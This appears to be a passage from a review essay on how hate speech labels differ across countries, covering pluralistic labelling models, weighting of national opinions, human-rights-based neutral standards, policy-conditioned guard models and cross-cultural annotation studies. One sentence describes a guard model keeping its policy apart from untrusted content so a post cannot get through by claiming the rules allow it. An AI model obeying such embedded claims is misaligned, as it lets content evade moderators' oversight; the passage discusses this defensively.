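| Confidence in wrong answers on boundary cases | 71.0 | 64.8 | 49.5 |

Separate heads widened the gap between agreed and disputed posts and did worse on the boundary cases. On disputed posts in the "offensive" category, accuracy fell from 45.4 percent with majority labels to 24.5 percent with separate heads. Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't repair the labels and that projects should collect them differently, for example with a graded scale of harm instead of a sharp line between offensive and hateful.

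That conclusion seems too strong. The accuracy figures apparently treat the majority label as correct, which penalises a model for predicting dissenters' labels. The model also averaged its 106 heads to produce each answer, which reintroduced the pooling that separate heads were meant to avoid. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge the averaging problem and call a jury the natural next test, but HateXplain doesn't record the annotator backgrounds that a jury needs. Also, each post's label came from only three workers. If workers have different thresholds, the label from three of them will often differ from the average of 106, and a model can't predict that difference without knowing which three labelled the post.

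More encouragingly, the version with separate heads was much less confident in its wrong answers, which fits what Davani and colleagues found on the Gab posts. Together, the two studies suggest that separate heads are better at detecting disagreement than at resolving it. A platform can use them to identify disputed posts and send those to a human reviewer, though the reviewer will also have their own norms.

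Grouping annotators may work better than modelling each one. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate how often each pair of annotators agrees on the posts both labelled, corrected for chance. A standard clustering algorithm then groups annotators who label similarly, usually into three clusters. Each cluster's majority label becomes a training target. The method needs no information about nationality, so in a mixed pool it could group a Thai student with a Belgian and put a Thai royalist in a different cluster. That is attractive, given Xu and Jurgens's warning that group identity often predicts individual labels poorly.

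Belay and colleagues ran the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. On the 13 hate speech datasets, training on majority labels gave an average F1 of 61.2, and a shared model with one head per cluster gave 73.9. Part of that gain comes from isiZulu, where the majority baseline scored only 21.0. The annotators had agreed unanimously on about 81 percent of the isiZulu posts, so something probably went wrong in training that baseline. Without isiZulu, the averages are 64.6 and 72.6.

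In 25 of the 40 datasets, every annotator labelled every post, so each annotator became a cluster of one. The other 15 datasets allow a comparison between clusters and individuals. With a shared encoder, clusters did better on 11 of the 15, but on hate speech they did better on three datasets and worse on three. Belay and colleagues scored every method against majority labels, so their results show that modelling annotators separately in training can improve predictions of the majority label. They didn't test whether the output preserves the minority's view, or how well clusters work when they span several countries.

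Belay and colleagues produce a single label by giving each cluster one vote. In their Nigerian Pidgin data, a cluster with 1,266 labels counted as much as one with 9,736. That may be fair to a small group with a distinctive view, but it is a choice about whose judgment counts, and researchers can't use the clustering algorithm to justify it.

### Weighing countries against each other

A platform can store fifty estimates for a post, but if it makes one decision for all its users, it has to combine them. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

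*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability that an annotator from country *i* would call the post harmful, *w*ᵢ is that country's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 in country A, 0.4 in country B and 0.2 in country C. A is small but has many platform users, while C is large but has few.

| Basis for the weights | A | B | C | Pooled score |
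|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Population | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| User base | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.68 |

If the platform removes posts that score above 0.5, it removes this post under user-base weights and keeps it under population weights. Equal weights give a score of exactly 0.5, so the outcome depends on whether the rule says "above 0.5" or "at least 0.5". The model's estimates are the same in all three rows and could all be perfectly accurate.

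The decision also depends on the threshold. At 0.3, the post comes down under all three sets of weights, and at 0.7 it stays up under all three. Weights can change the decision only when some countries fall above the threshold and others below it, because the pooled score always lies between the lowest and highest national probabilities. An explicit threat to kill someone may score above 0.8 in every country, in which case the weights would not affect the decision at any threshold up to 0.8.

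Population weights treat every person equally, including people who don't use the platform but have to live with its effects. A public body trying to estimate what people worldwide consider harmful could defend the weights on that ground. But they also let large countries overrule small ones. Thailand has roughly six times as many people as Belgium, so population weights would give the parasite post a score of about 0.70, and Belgians would lose a post about their own king that 90 percent of them accept.

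A company can more easily defend weights based on its user base. Its users see the posts and live under its rules, and it already knows roughly how many there are in each country. But people who leave because of abuse stop counting, which makes the abuse look more acceptable to those who remain. A government that blocks the platform reduces its citizens' weight to almost nothing. The rules would also change as the company gained users in one country and lost them in another, even if nobody changed their mind about what is harmful.

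Equal weights treat each country as a community with its own claim to be heard, much as the United Nations General Assembly gives each member state one vote. They keep Thailand's larger population from outvoting Belgium's, but they also count each Belgian about six times as much as each Thai. A body that governments had jointly created could justify this by their consent. A private platform has no such consent, and equal weights appeal to it mostly because they look impartial.

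Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving the most weight to the people a post attacks, arguing that they are the most affected and usually have the most relevant experience. This is persuasive for ethnic slurs but harder to apply when the target is powerful, since a ruling party or a dominant church could claim the decisive vote on criticism of itself.

Whoever sets the weights also needs some authority to do so. The moderators who designed juries for Gordon and colleagues at least had experience of running communities. An engineer who allocates jury seats to Thailand and Belgium has a weaker claim, and Gordon and colleagues defend their method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". Davani and colleagues warn against choosing the weights that best reproduce the majority label. That would push out the annotators who disagree most and could marginalise them further than a simple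 vote does. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general-purpose chatbot should represent but don't answer.

### Never pooling

A platform can avoid weighing countries against each other by acting separately in each. It could hide the post in country A, where the probability is 0.9, and show it in B and C. Jokes about the king would stay visible in Belgium however many Thais objected. The pluralistic model would then work as fifty local labellers that share an encoder, which should be cheaper to maintain than fifty separate models.

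This works when the decision concerns what a particular reader sees, but not when one decision must cover every country, such as whether to close the author's account or include the post in a single chatbot's training data. For example, a platform can hide a Belgian's insult to the Thai king from Thai readers, but it still has to decide whether the author broke a rule.

Separate figures for each country still pool people who disagree. The 80 percent figure for Thailand combines royalists and their opponents, so a platform that hides the post from all Thais lets the majority decide for the minority. The platform could instead apply each user's own preferences, but hiding a slur only from people who dislike slurs does little for the group it targets.

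The platform could also act automatically only when all the countries fall on the same side of the threshold, and send the remaining posts to human review. The model then wouldn't decide the hardest cases. But each post is either up or down until someone reviews it, so the platform has still chosen a default.

### The cost of many labels per item

Three annotators give little information about a country's norms. If 80 percent of Thais find a post unacceptable, most of a random group of three will still call it acceptable about one time in ten. With 100 annotators, the estimated share would usually fall within 8 percentage points of the true one. At the earlier guess of one judgment a minute and $18 an hour, labeling 10,000 posts in each of fifty countries, with 100 labels per post, would cost $15 million.

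A project doesn't need to collect all of those labels, because a model can fill in many of the missing ones. The dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used has only five labels per comment and 20 comments per annotator. A sensible project might collect three labels per country on each of 10,000 posts for training, at a cost of $450,000, and 100 per country on each of another 500 posts for testing, at a cost of $750,000. The test set is most likely to be cut, but without it nobody could check a prediction such as 80 percent of Thais objecting to a post.

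Language may be a bigger obstacle than money. A direct comparison requires people in all fifty countries to judge the same post, but few Belgians can read a post in Thai, and translating it can remove the insult or the joke. A platform that never pools judgments across countries could collect them only where people are likely to see the post, but one that does pool them needs an estimate for every country it gives weight to.

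Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that a post attacks. They acknowledge that repeated exposure to slurs and threats against one's own group does psychological damage, so they call for proper pay, content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

Davani and colleagues warn that keeping a record of each person's labels can make annotators identifiable when the pool is small. In Thailand, a file showing that an annotator regularly approves of insults to the king could endanger that person. Collecting less personal information helps somewhat. Fleisig and colleagues found that questions about annotators' online habits and experience of toxic content reduced prediction error as much as demographic questions did, from 0.88 to 0.79, while using both reduced it to 0.69. But estimating opinion by country still requires at least each annotator's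 country.

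## One neutral standard for every country

A company that applies one standard everywhere doesn't have to ask annotators where they live or decide how much weight each country gets. But it still has to choose a standard, and people use "neutral" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

If a model is asked only whether the parasite post is offensive, it applies its default norm, so its answer may favour one country. It can still seem neutral because nobody has told it whose norms to apply.

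An average over many countries is also not a neutral standard, though it can seem like one. An average of Thai and Belgian opinion, for example, is neither country's view, and it changes with the weight given to each country.

A shared core is a short list of harms that people condemn nearly everywhere. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a good candidate for the list. Both the Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court make it a crime, according to the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) guide *Special considerations for hate speech*.

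A written rule can go well beyond that core. Many people would reject a rule against calling for hatred of a religious group, for example. Such a rule is neutral only in the sense that the labeller applies the same wording to posts from every country.

People who argue for a single standard defend the shared core or the written rule, because they can justify the core by wide agreement and the rule by its text. The default norm has neither justification, and it may change when the developer releases a new model. An average depends on weights that need their own defence, and a score such as 0.51 doesn't give a user whose post is removed a reason they can contest.

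### The case for one written rule

Under a single rule, a Thai student and a Belgian student who post the same sentence about their kings get the same label. If each country had its own labellers, the Thai student, who already risks prison, might also have the post removed. A single rule also gives a minority whose neighbours mostly despise it the same protection from slurs as it would get in a more tolerant country.

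People can also read a written rule and object to it. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, worry about what they call value imposition, in which the local values of the people who build a system shape its behaviour worldwide and those affected have little chance to contest them. They propose making the values explicit and debating them openly. A national labeller can have a published rule too, so this advantage comes more from writing the rule down than from applying it everywhere. Still, a single rule lets everyone debate the same text instead of dividing the public's attention among fifty.

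Advocates also expect one rule to help a platform resist governments. Suppose Thai officials ask a platform to remove the parasite post. A platform with one rule can answer that the post doesn't break it, whereas a platform whose Thai labeller enforces Article 112 would already have labelled the post a violation. If Thai law still obliges the platform to act, it can block the post in Thailand, record the block as a legal order and leave the label at "acceptable". The public can then see how much speech the government removed. But a single rule also means that a government with power over the company's headquarters could change the labels for everyone.

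A single rule lets researchers compare countries using the same definitions. But the model may still apply that rule better in some languages than in others.

### Human rights as the source of the rule

Someone still has to write the neutral standard. Prabhakaran and colleagues look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept for their own reasons, which philosophers call an overlapping consensus. They propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1948. Its drafting committee included members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as the Western powers. In response to the charge that human rights are a Western export, Prabhakaran and colleagues cite support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought and point out that anti-colonial movements have used them against Western states.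 They concede that rights leave out some important things, such as certain collective goods, and claim only that a system must respect them as a minimum.

A labeller can't apply the declaration directly, because it protects both free expression and freedom from discrimination, and these conflict in cases of hate speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, has more specific tests. Article 19 protects expression and allows a state to restrict it only through law, and only when the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Any ban under Article 20 must also satisfy Article 19, according to a summary in IRIS, a European legal newsletter.

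The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, stated in *General comment No. 34* (2011) that an insult to a public figure isn't enough to justify a penalty and that people may legitimately criticise heads of state. It also expressed concern about lese-majesty laws.

For incitement there is a more detailed test in OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts adopted in Morocco after the UN human rights office had held workshops in several regions. Courts should look at

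- the social and political context
- the speaker's position
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the words
- how far the words spread
- how likely they are to cause harm, and how soon.

A statement should count as a crime only if it meets all six parts, according to the UN's summary, *One Pager Threshold Test* (2022).

The six parts don't apply to the parasite post, because it attacks one man for living at public expense, doesn't mention his nationality, race or religion, and doesn't call for any action against him. A labeller that followed these tests would mark it "acceptable" in both countries, as the Belgian Constitutional Court's reasoning would suggest. A Thai royalist might reasonably ask why a standard that gives the Belgian answer is neutral. Defenders of the standard can reply that Belgium's own 1847 law and Spain's punishment of Valtònyc for insulting the Spanish king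 would also have failed it. The standard is also close to what the Thammasat students were asking for.

If the post said the same thing about an ethnic minority, the six parts would matter. A teenager who sent it to thirty friends in a quiet year would probably not meet the threshold, but a general who broadcast it during ethnic violence might. A model that sees only the text can judge the content and form and guess the intent. It needs account data to assess the speaker and the spread, and knowledge of current local events to assess the context and the likely harm, so even this international standard requires a lot of local information.

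The six-part test also sets the threshold for criminal punishment, and that threshold is much too high for everyday moderation. A platform that removed only criminal incitement would leave up most racial abuse. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, explains that the Rabat plan distinguishes speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that deserves only civil or administrative sanctions, and speech that deserves no sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. A pipeline could use these levels as separate labels, but the company would still have to write the criteria for the lower two, which cover most of the posts people argue about.

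### Putting the rule in the prompt

An ordinary guard model learns its categories in training, so its owner has to retrain it when the policy changes. A policy-conditioned labeller takes the written policy as part of its input, along with the item to judge. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one such labeller, a guard that checks the behaviour of AI agents. The policy is a numbered list of rules in plain language, and the guard returns the numbers of the rules in the current policy that the agent broke. The policy goes in a trusted part of the input and the material to judge goes in an untrusted part, which should make it harder for someone to get a post through by writing in it that the rules allow it. The 4-billion-parameter version was right 89 percent of the time on one test of custom policies and 72 percent on another.

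In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-conditioned model with public weights, and built a competitor, BabelGuard. They collected 17 laws, bills and guidelines about AI from 13 jurisdictions and had GPT-5 extract the rules in the original languages. The Chinese documents yielded 157 rules and the Turkish one only 10. Models then wrote requests and replies that broke or followed each rule. Five models labelled every item after being shown the rule, and the team kept items on which at least four agreed. In a sample checked by hand, people's answers matched these labels 81.6 percent of the time.

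BabelSafe's rules differ by jurisdiction, so the benchmark doesn't use a neutral standard, but a company could use the same kind of model to apply one rule everywhere. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for "plain requests", which are the basic test items, and "disguised requests", which put the same violations into professional or bureaucratic language.

| Model | Rule in the input? | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Replies |
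|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 85 | 84 | 61 |
| BabelGuard 7B | Yes | 97 | 90 | 66 |
| BabelGuard 7B | No | 95 | 88 | 54 |
| BabelGuard 7B, on rules left out of its training | Yes | 83 | 82 | 59 |
| BabelGuard 7B, on rules left out of its training | No | 72 | 69 | 42 |

The third row shows that BabelGuard does almost as well without the rules it was trained on in the prompt, at least for requests. The last two rows are better evidence that it can apply a rule it is given, since supplying an unfamiliar one raises the average F1 from 61 to 75. But that is still lower than its score on familiar rules that are left out of the prompt. A company that wrote a new standard and pasted it into the prompt should expect results like the fourth row, or worse, because Zhao and colleagues regard entirely new regulatory systems as an open problem. Many of BabelSafe's rules also concern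 the duties of AI companies, such as keeping records and providing human oversight, so success on them is little evidence of how well BabelGuard would label insults.

BabelGuard returns a general verdict of safe or unsafe and, separately, a verdict on the supplied rule. It could therefore label the parasite post unsafe but find no violation of the supplied rule. A company that acted on the general verdict would enforce the model's default norm instead of the rule it had published.

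The model also gives a reason for each decision, which should help users who want to appeal, but the reasons are always in English. GPT-5 was told to treat each label as correct and justify it when it wrote the training examples, so BabelGuard may have learned to justify its labels more than to explain how it reached them.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that judges text and images and accepts a policy written in free text. If the operator supplies neither a policy nor a list of categories, the model uses 24 default categories, including "Immoral/Unethical" and "Needs Caution". It averaged an F1 of 85 on two tests of custom policies, compared with 83 for the best competitor.

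The scores behind that average vary widely by policy. The model scored 100 on a policy for a language-learning service, 81 on an Arab book publisher's and 72 on a game company's. Having it reason in writing before it answered raised the game company score to 83 but lowered the score on a film company's policy from 86 to 73. Singh and colleagues warn that their annotators' cultural backgrounds may affect the labels, and that the model may block too much from some communities and miss harms in less represented languages and dialects. On PolyGuard, a multilingual test of general safety, the model's F1 for prompts was 85 in English and 78 in Thai. A researcher who used the model to compare the two languages would have to allow for that gap, even if the same rule applied to both.

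### Whether the model follows the rule

A good score on a moderation benchmark doesn't prove that a model applies the rule it was given, because many posts would get the same label under almost any rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, therefore looked for items on which two rules require different labels. They used three criteria. The appearance criterion covers severe or repeated offensive language. The intent criterion covers text whose author endorses or encourages harm. The facilitation criterion covers text that gives usable instructions or details that someone could imitate.

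The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe on intent but safe on facilitation, since it contains no instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B labeled it unsafe on both. It also labeled as facilitation a question about which piracy websites to avoid, apparently because the question mentioned piracy.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, then combined the scores by formula to get correct labels for thousands of items. Under the intent criterion, for example, a text is unsafe if its harmful theme scores above 3, the author's support for the harm scores above 3, and the support score is more than 2 points higher than the score for the author's critical or neutral distance. A news report that quotes a threat has a harmful theme but scores high on distance, so the formula labels it safe.

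They then tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and a small Qwen model on four datasets. Where the intent and facilitation rules required different labels, the models got both right between 6 and 53 percent of the time. Random guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time. On ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot conversations, no model got both right more than 17 percent of the time. The models often gave the same answer under both rules.

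Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the appearance criterion more tolerant of casual swearing than the usual definitions of toxicity, to test whether models would follow its wording or fall back on what they had learned. On a set of online comments, accuracy was between 57 and 63 percent, and most of the errors were false alarms.

Some of these errors may come from GPT-4.1's labels. Five language-technology researchers checked 200 items, and their majority label matched the formula 84 percent of the time on intent and 98 percent on facilitation. If those mismatches are independent, both target labels are right about 82 percent of the time (0.84 × 0.98), so wrong targets can't explain most of the failures. The criteria were only a few sentences long, so a fuller policy with examples might help, and newer models may do better.

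The results matter most for the claim that people can contest a written rule. If the model applies its default norm regardless of the rule, a user can read the rule, correctly conclude that their post complies, and still have it removed. Defenders of the design can answer that people misapply rules too, since the five researchers agreed with one another only 70 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the criterion. With a written rule, a company can at least detect the problem by running the same posts under two rules that require different labels and checking whether the labels change.

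### Words that need a local reading

A labeller applying a rule against "degrading" language has to know what counts as degrading in each place. Llama Guard missed the Taiwanese question about gay people dying out because it misinterpreted the post. The rule itself was adequate, since most people who understood the question would agree that it breaks a rule against wishing death on a group.

Defenders of a neutral standard can therefore separate meaning from norms. Local annotators would explain what the post means and how people there use the phrase, and the common rule would determine the label. This works well for slang, irony and coded spelling, but less well for deciding what counts as "degrading", because people who understand "parasite" the same way can still disagree about whether it degrades a king or only criticises him.

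The drafters could replace the vague word with a concrete description such as "compares a person to an animal, a disease or a parasite". Thai and Belgian annotators would probably agree that the post meets that description. But the rule would then remove the post in both countries, along with much ordinary political abuse. An exception for public figures would fix this case, but the drafters would have to decide whether a king counts as a public figure. More specific wording makes labels more consistent, but each added detail favours one side of a dispute.

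### Which groups the rule protects

Article 20 of the covenant covers national, racial and religious hatred. The hate category that Zhang and colleagues took from OpenAI's moderation guidelines also covers gender, sexual orientation, disability and caste, among other traits. The Taiwanese question about gay people would break a rule based on OpenAI's list but not one based on Article 20.

These lists reflect the history their drafters had in mind. As Prabhakaran and colleagues recount, the modern human rights system grew out of the Second World War and the Holocaust, which helps explain the attention to race, nationality and religion. A list written mainly in response to another country's history would probably start with different traits. A uniform rule doesn't protect people who face hatred for a trait that isn't on the list, however evenly the labeller applies it.

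The drafters can add to the list in public, after hearing from people in many countries. They could also end it with a general phrase such as "or any other status". That would cover groups they forgot, but a royalist could argue that royal birth is a status too, so the labeller would have to decide which groups qualify.

### What a shared core leaves undecided

A standard limited to harms that people condemn nearly everywhere avoids most of these disputes. How much it covers depends heavily on how many countries must agree. Suppose that, for a certain kind of post, the majority in each of fifty countries has a 95 percent chance of condemning it, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty condemn it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, while the chance that at least 45 do is about 96 percent. Real countries share religions, languages and legal traditions, so their views aren't independent,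 but the choice between "all" and "nearly all" would still determine how much the standard covers and how many countries can be outvoted.

The parasite post falls outside any plausible core, but the labeller must still classify it. If everything outside the core counts as acceptable, the norms of the most permissive countries settle every dispute. Human rights lawyers can defend that outcome on principle, because they treat restrictions on speech as exceptions that need justification. People who think a community may protect what it holds sacred don't accept that premise.

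The labeller could instead return a third answer, "outside the standard", and leave the post to local rules or a human reviewer. Prabhakaran and colleagues similarly describe human rights as a baseline to build on in particular contexts. With this third answer, the platform would have one rule for incitement to genocide but would still need a local labeller or a pluralistic model for insults to kings.

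## How far judgments of harm differ by country

A platform needs local labellers or a pluralistic model only if people in different countries would label the same item differently. The Thai and Belgian figures for the parasite post are invented, but several teams have compared the labels that people in different countries gave to the same posts, memes or conversations.

### Five countries, one language

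Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built the CREHate dataset from 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing collection that mostly reflects North America and gathered 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five annotators in each of those four countries and the United States read a UN definition of hate speech and labelled each post "hate" or "non-hate". Each country's label for a post was the one most of its five annotators chose.

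The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2 percent of the posts. Labels from pairs of countries matched on 78.8 percent on average, ranging from 74.0 percent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 percent for Australia and Britain.

Some of the differences probably come from gaps in local knowledge. Annotators in every country except South Africa labelled a racist joke about trees in Harlem hateful, and the South Africans may not have known that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Other differences look more like differences in norms. Australians and Britons labelled a Singaporean's complaint about "holier than thou" Malays hateful, but Singaporeans didn't. Malay Singaporeans may have judged it differently from other Singaporeans, but Lee and colleagues left differences between the country's ethnic groups to later research.

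### The best a single label can do

If a platform gives each post one worldwide label, the most accurate choice is the label that most countries chose. On CREHate, even a model that always picked that label would often be wrong for some countries.

| Countries that agree | Share of posts | Countries the label matches | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 56.2% | 5 of 5 | 56.2 |
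| Four | 25.5% | 4 of 5 | 20.4 |
| Three | 18.3% | 3 of 5 | 11.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 87.6 |

A perfect single label would therefore match the average country on about 87.6 percent of posts, and improving the model cannot raise that figure.

Local labellers couldn't recover all of the other 12.4 percent, though. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people consider a post hateful. A random panel of five will still label it "non-hate" about 32 percent of the time, and two such panels will disagree about 43 percent of the time. A local labeller can learn that most people there object to the post, but it can't predict how a particular five people voted. A panel of 101 would mislabel the post only about 2 percent of the time.

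Lee and colleagues checked how much of the disagreement would remain if they ignored nationality. They drew two random groups of five labels from the 25 on each post and compared the groups' majorities, repeating this 100,000 times. The mixed groups agreed on 81 percent of posts on average, only about two points more than pairs of countries did. If five mixed groups split in the same proportions as the five countries, a single label would fall short by about 11 points for them too (12.4 × 19/21.2).

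Much of the 12.4 points is therefore probably noise, though 11 likely overestimates that noise. Groups drawn from the mixed pool should disagree more than two panels from one country would, because the pool includes any national differences that exist. Lee and colleagues couldn't compare two panels from the same country because they had only five labels per country.

Agreement also varied widely around the average, depending on the pair of countries. Australians and Britons agreed more often than the mixed groups did, so they would lose little by sharing a labeller. Agreement between Singaporeans and South Africans was seven points lower than in the mixed groups, a gap of more than eight standard deviations of the random results. On this evidence, a company that can afford only one extra labeller should build it for Singapore rather than Australia.

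Lee and colleagues also examined why countries disagreed on 400 of the 692 posts that divided them. They attributed 44.3 percent to ambiguity, above all sarcasm, and 37.5 percent to subjectivity, such as an annotator's own view of a divisive topic. Local explanations of what a post means would help mainly with the ambiguous posts.

### Memes in five languages

The countries in CREHate share a language and much of their history. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) compares countries that have less in common. It uses 300 English memes, with captions translated into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers of each language annotated each meme. The English speakers were from the United States, the German speakers from Germany, the Spanish speakers from Mexico, the Hindi speakers from India and the Mandarin speakers from China, though some of the Indian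 and Chinese annotators lived abroad.

Pairs of countries agreed on 74 percent of the memes on average, compared with 79 percent for randomly mixed groups. That gap of five points is more than twice the gap in CREHate. The United States and India agreed on only 67 percent. All five countries agreed on 44 percent of the memes, four agreed on 30 percent and three on 26 percent, so the ceiling for a single label is about 84 percent. (Those splits imply an average pairwise agreement of about 72 percent, slightly below the reported 74.)

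Agreement between countries varied widely by topic. It averaged 78 percent on religion and 77 percent on ethnicity, close to the level for mixed groups across all topics, but only 61 percent on memes about transgender people. On those memes, the United States and China agreed just 42 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected if both had labeled at random. The category contained perhaps twenty memes, made by adding different captions to only three images, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a platform that looked only at the overall average would miss a difference of this size.

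Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why Indians and Americans disagreed about some of the memes. About 85 percent of the explanations concerned culture, such as sensitivity about minorities or a stereotype that doesn't exist in one of the countries. Another 10.3 percent concerned ambiguity, which includes chance and personal taste, and 5.2 percent concerned language errors. These figures probably exaggerate the role of culture, because people asked to explain a disagreement between two countries will tend to find a cultural reason, even when another panel of five Indians would have agreed with the Americans. Mixed groups disagreed on 21 percent of the memes and these two countries on 33 percent, so chance may account for well over a tenth of the disagreement between the two countries.

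A third comparison, *DIASAFETY-CC* by Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, found much larger differences but is harder to interpret. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 user-chatbot exchanges that Western annotators had labelled. The share labelled unsafe rose from 46 to 88 percent. All six volunteers agreed with the original label on only 32.6 percent of the exchanges.

Only part of this is a difference between countries. In two of the five categories, which contain about half the exchanges, classifiers had supplied the original labels and people had checked only 200 samples. Ajayi and colleagues also counted a three-three tie as unsafe. But in the other three categories the unsafe share rose from 49 to 95 percent, too large a change to attribute to classifiers. The volunteers often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's swearing or prejudice, even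 if its own words were inoffensive.

The three Nigerians also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the three Indians, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training a "Nigerian" labeller on the three Nigerians' majority vote would therefore be rash.

### Differences between people in the same country

Agreement is also low in larger projects. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, including 45,000 in Arabic. Their agreement, measured on the same kind of scale, averaged 0.47 across languages and 0.57 across samples from English-speaking countries. In CREHate, the comparable figures range from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. If about half the labels are "hate", 0.40 means two people from the same country disagree on roughly 30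 percent of posts.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues compared individual and national differences in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024). They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate the offensiveness of English social media comments on a five-point scale. Average scores ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Region still had an effect when the team controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status.

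Individual differences accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance in the ratings, country for 2.9 percent and region for 0.7 percent. Where someone lives is therefore a weak predictor of how severely they will judge harm.

Country may still matter to individual labels, because the percentages appear to measure how severely people rate comments overall. Suppose Thais condemned insults to kings and tolerated insults to elected politicians, while Belgians did the reverse. The two countries could have identical average scores while disagreeing about nearly every insult to a ruler, and country would explain none of the variance. Lee and colleagues' post-by-post comparison of labels better detects this kind of disagreement.

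Davani and colleagues also gave the participants a questionnaire on six moral concerns. Two of these concerns, Care (avoiding physical and emotional damage to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), helped explain the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 higher. The increase was 0.05 for Purity. A country's average score on either concern had no significant effect.

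Davani and colleagues conclude that people's own values matter more than their country's norms. The variance figures fit that conclusion, but the Care result supports it less than it appears to. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was 0.27, almost twice the individual effect. It was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 21 countries.

Half the participants also received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller among these participants but still significant. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a neutral standard. The definition was a single sentence about the top of the scale, so a full policy with examples might narrow the gap further.

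Political values matter as well. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries. Each read a post that called a group "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. Depending on the version, the post's author attacked someone of a different ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

Overall, 72.4 percent wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account. Support ranged from 56.1 percent in the United States to 82.1 percent in France, a gap of 26 points. The gap between people who put free speech first and people who put protection from harm first, measured at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scale, was 30 points within both the United States and Sweden. It was smallest in Slovakia, at 11 points. The gap between left and right was 24 points in Britain and 14 in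 France, while ideology made no clear difference in South Africa or Slovakia. An American who worries mainly about harm may therefore have more in common with the typical French respondent than with an American who worries mainly about censorship.

However, Theocharis and colleagues asked what the platform should do about the post, not whether it was hateful. An American could consider it hateful and still want it left up. A pipeline that separates labelling from removal decisions could use the same label in both countries and vary the response, so some of the national difference would not matter to the labeller.

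Describing a whole country as strict or lenient is also risky. In Multi3Hate, Chinese annotators labelled 63 percent of the memes hateful, more than any other country's annotators. In the 21-country study, participants from China gave the lowest offensiveness scores. The two studies used different languages (Mandarin for the memes, English for the comments) and asked different questions, and Davani and colleagues suspect that their pool of Chinese participants was unusual. A labeller set to be 10 percent stricter for China would suit the meme task but not the comment task.

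### What people condemn everywhere

The post that Theocharis and colleagues used is a fair example of what people in many countries condemn. They based it on wording that Twitter had cited as a violation and avoided slang and local references. Only 6.9 percent of respondents wanted the platform to do nothing. A majority in each of the ten countries favoured removal or suspension, although in the United States support fell to 47.9 percent when the target was someone of a different gender.

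In a survey by Oxford and the Technical University of Munich, 79 percent of respondents wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence, according to Cherwell's *Oxford study reveals support for online content moderation over freedom of speech* (2025). Among Americans, the figure was 63 percent. Only 17 percent of all respondents thought users should be free to post discriminatory attacks on groups. But Kosmidis, who worked on the survey, warned in the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* that there is no universal consensus on every trade-off between expression and moderation.

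People disagree more about milder abuse. Muhumuza and colleagues found that 42.6 percent of all disagreement in HateXplain was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Annotators split on 67.9 percent of the offensive posts but only 35.5 percent of the normal ones. If a platform would treat hateful and offensive posts the same way, a pipeline can avoid some of these disputes by putting them in a single category.

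Agreement is also higher when the question requires less evaluation. In *GENDIS* (2026), annotators labelled 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. In all three countries, they agreed more on whether a comment was about gender than on whether it was negative, positive or neutral. This supports writing a neutral standard with concrete descriptions instead of words such as "degrading".

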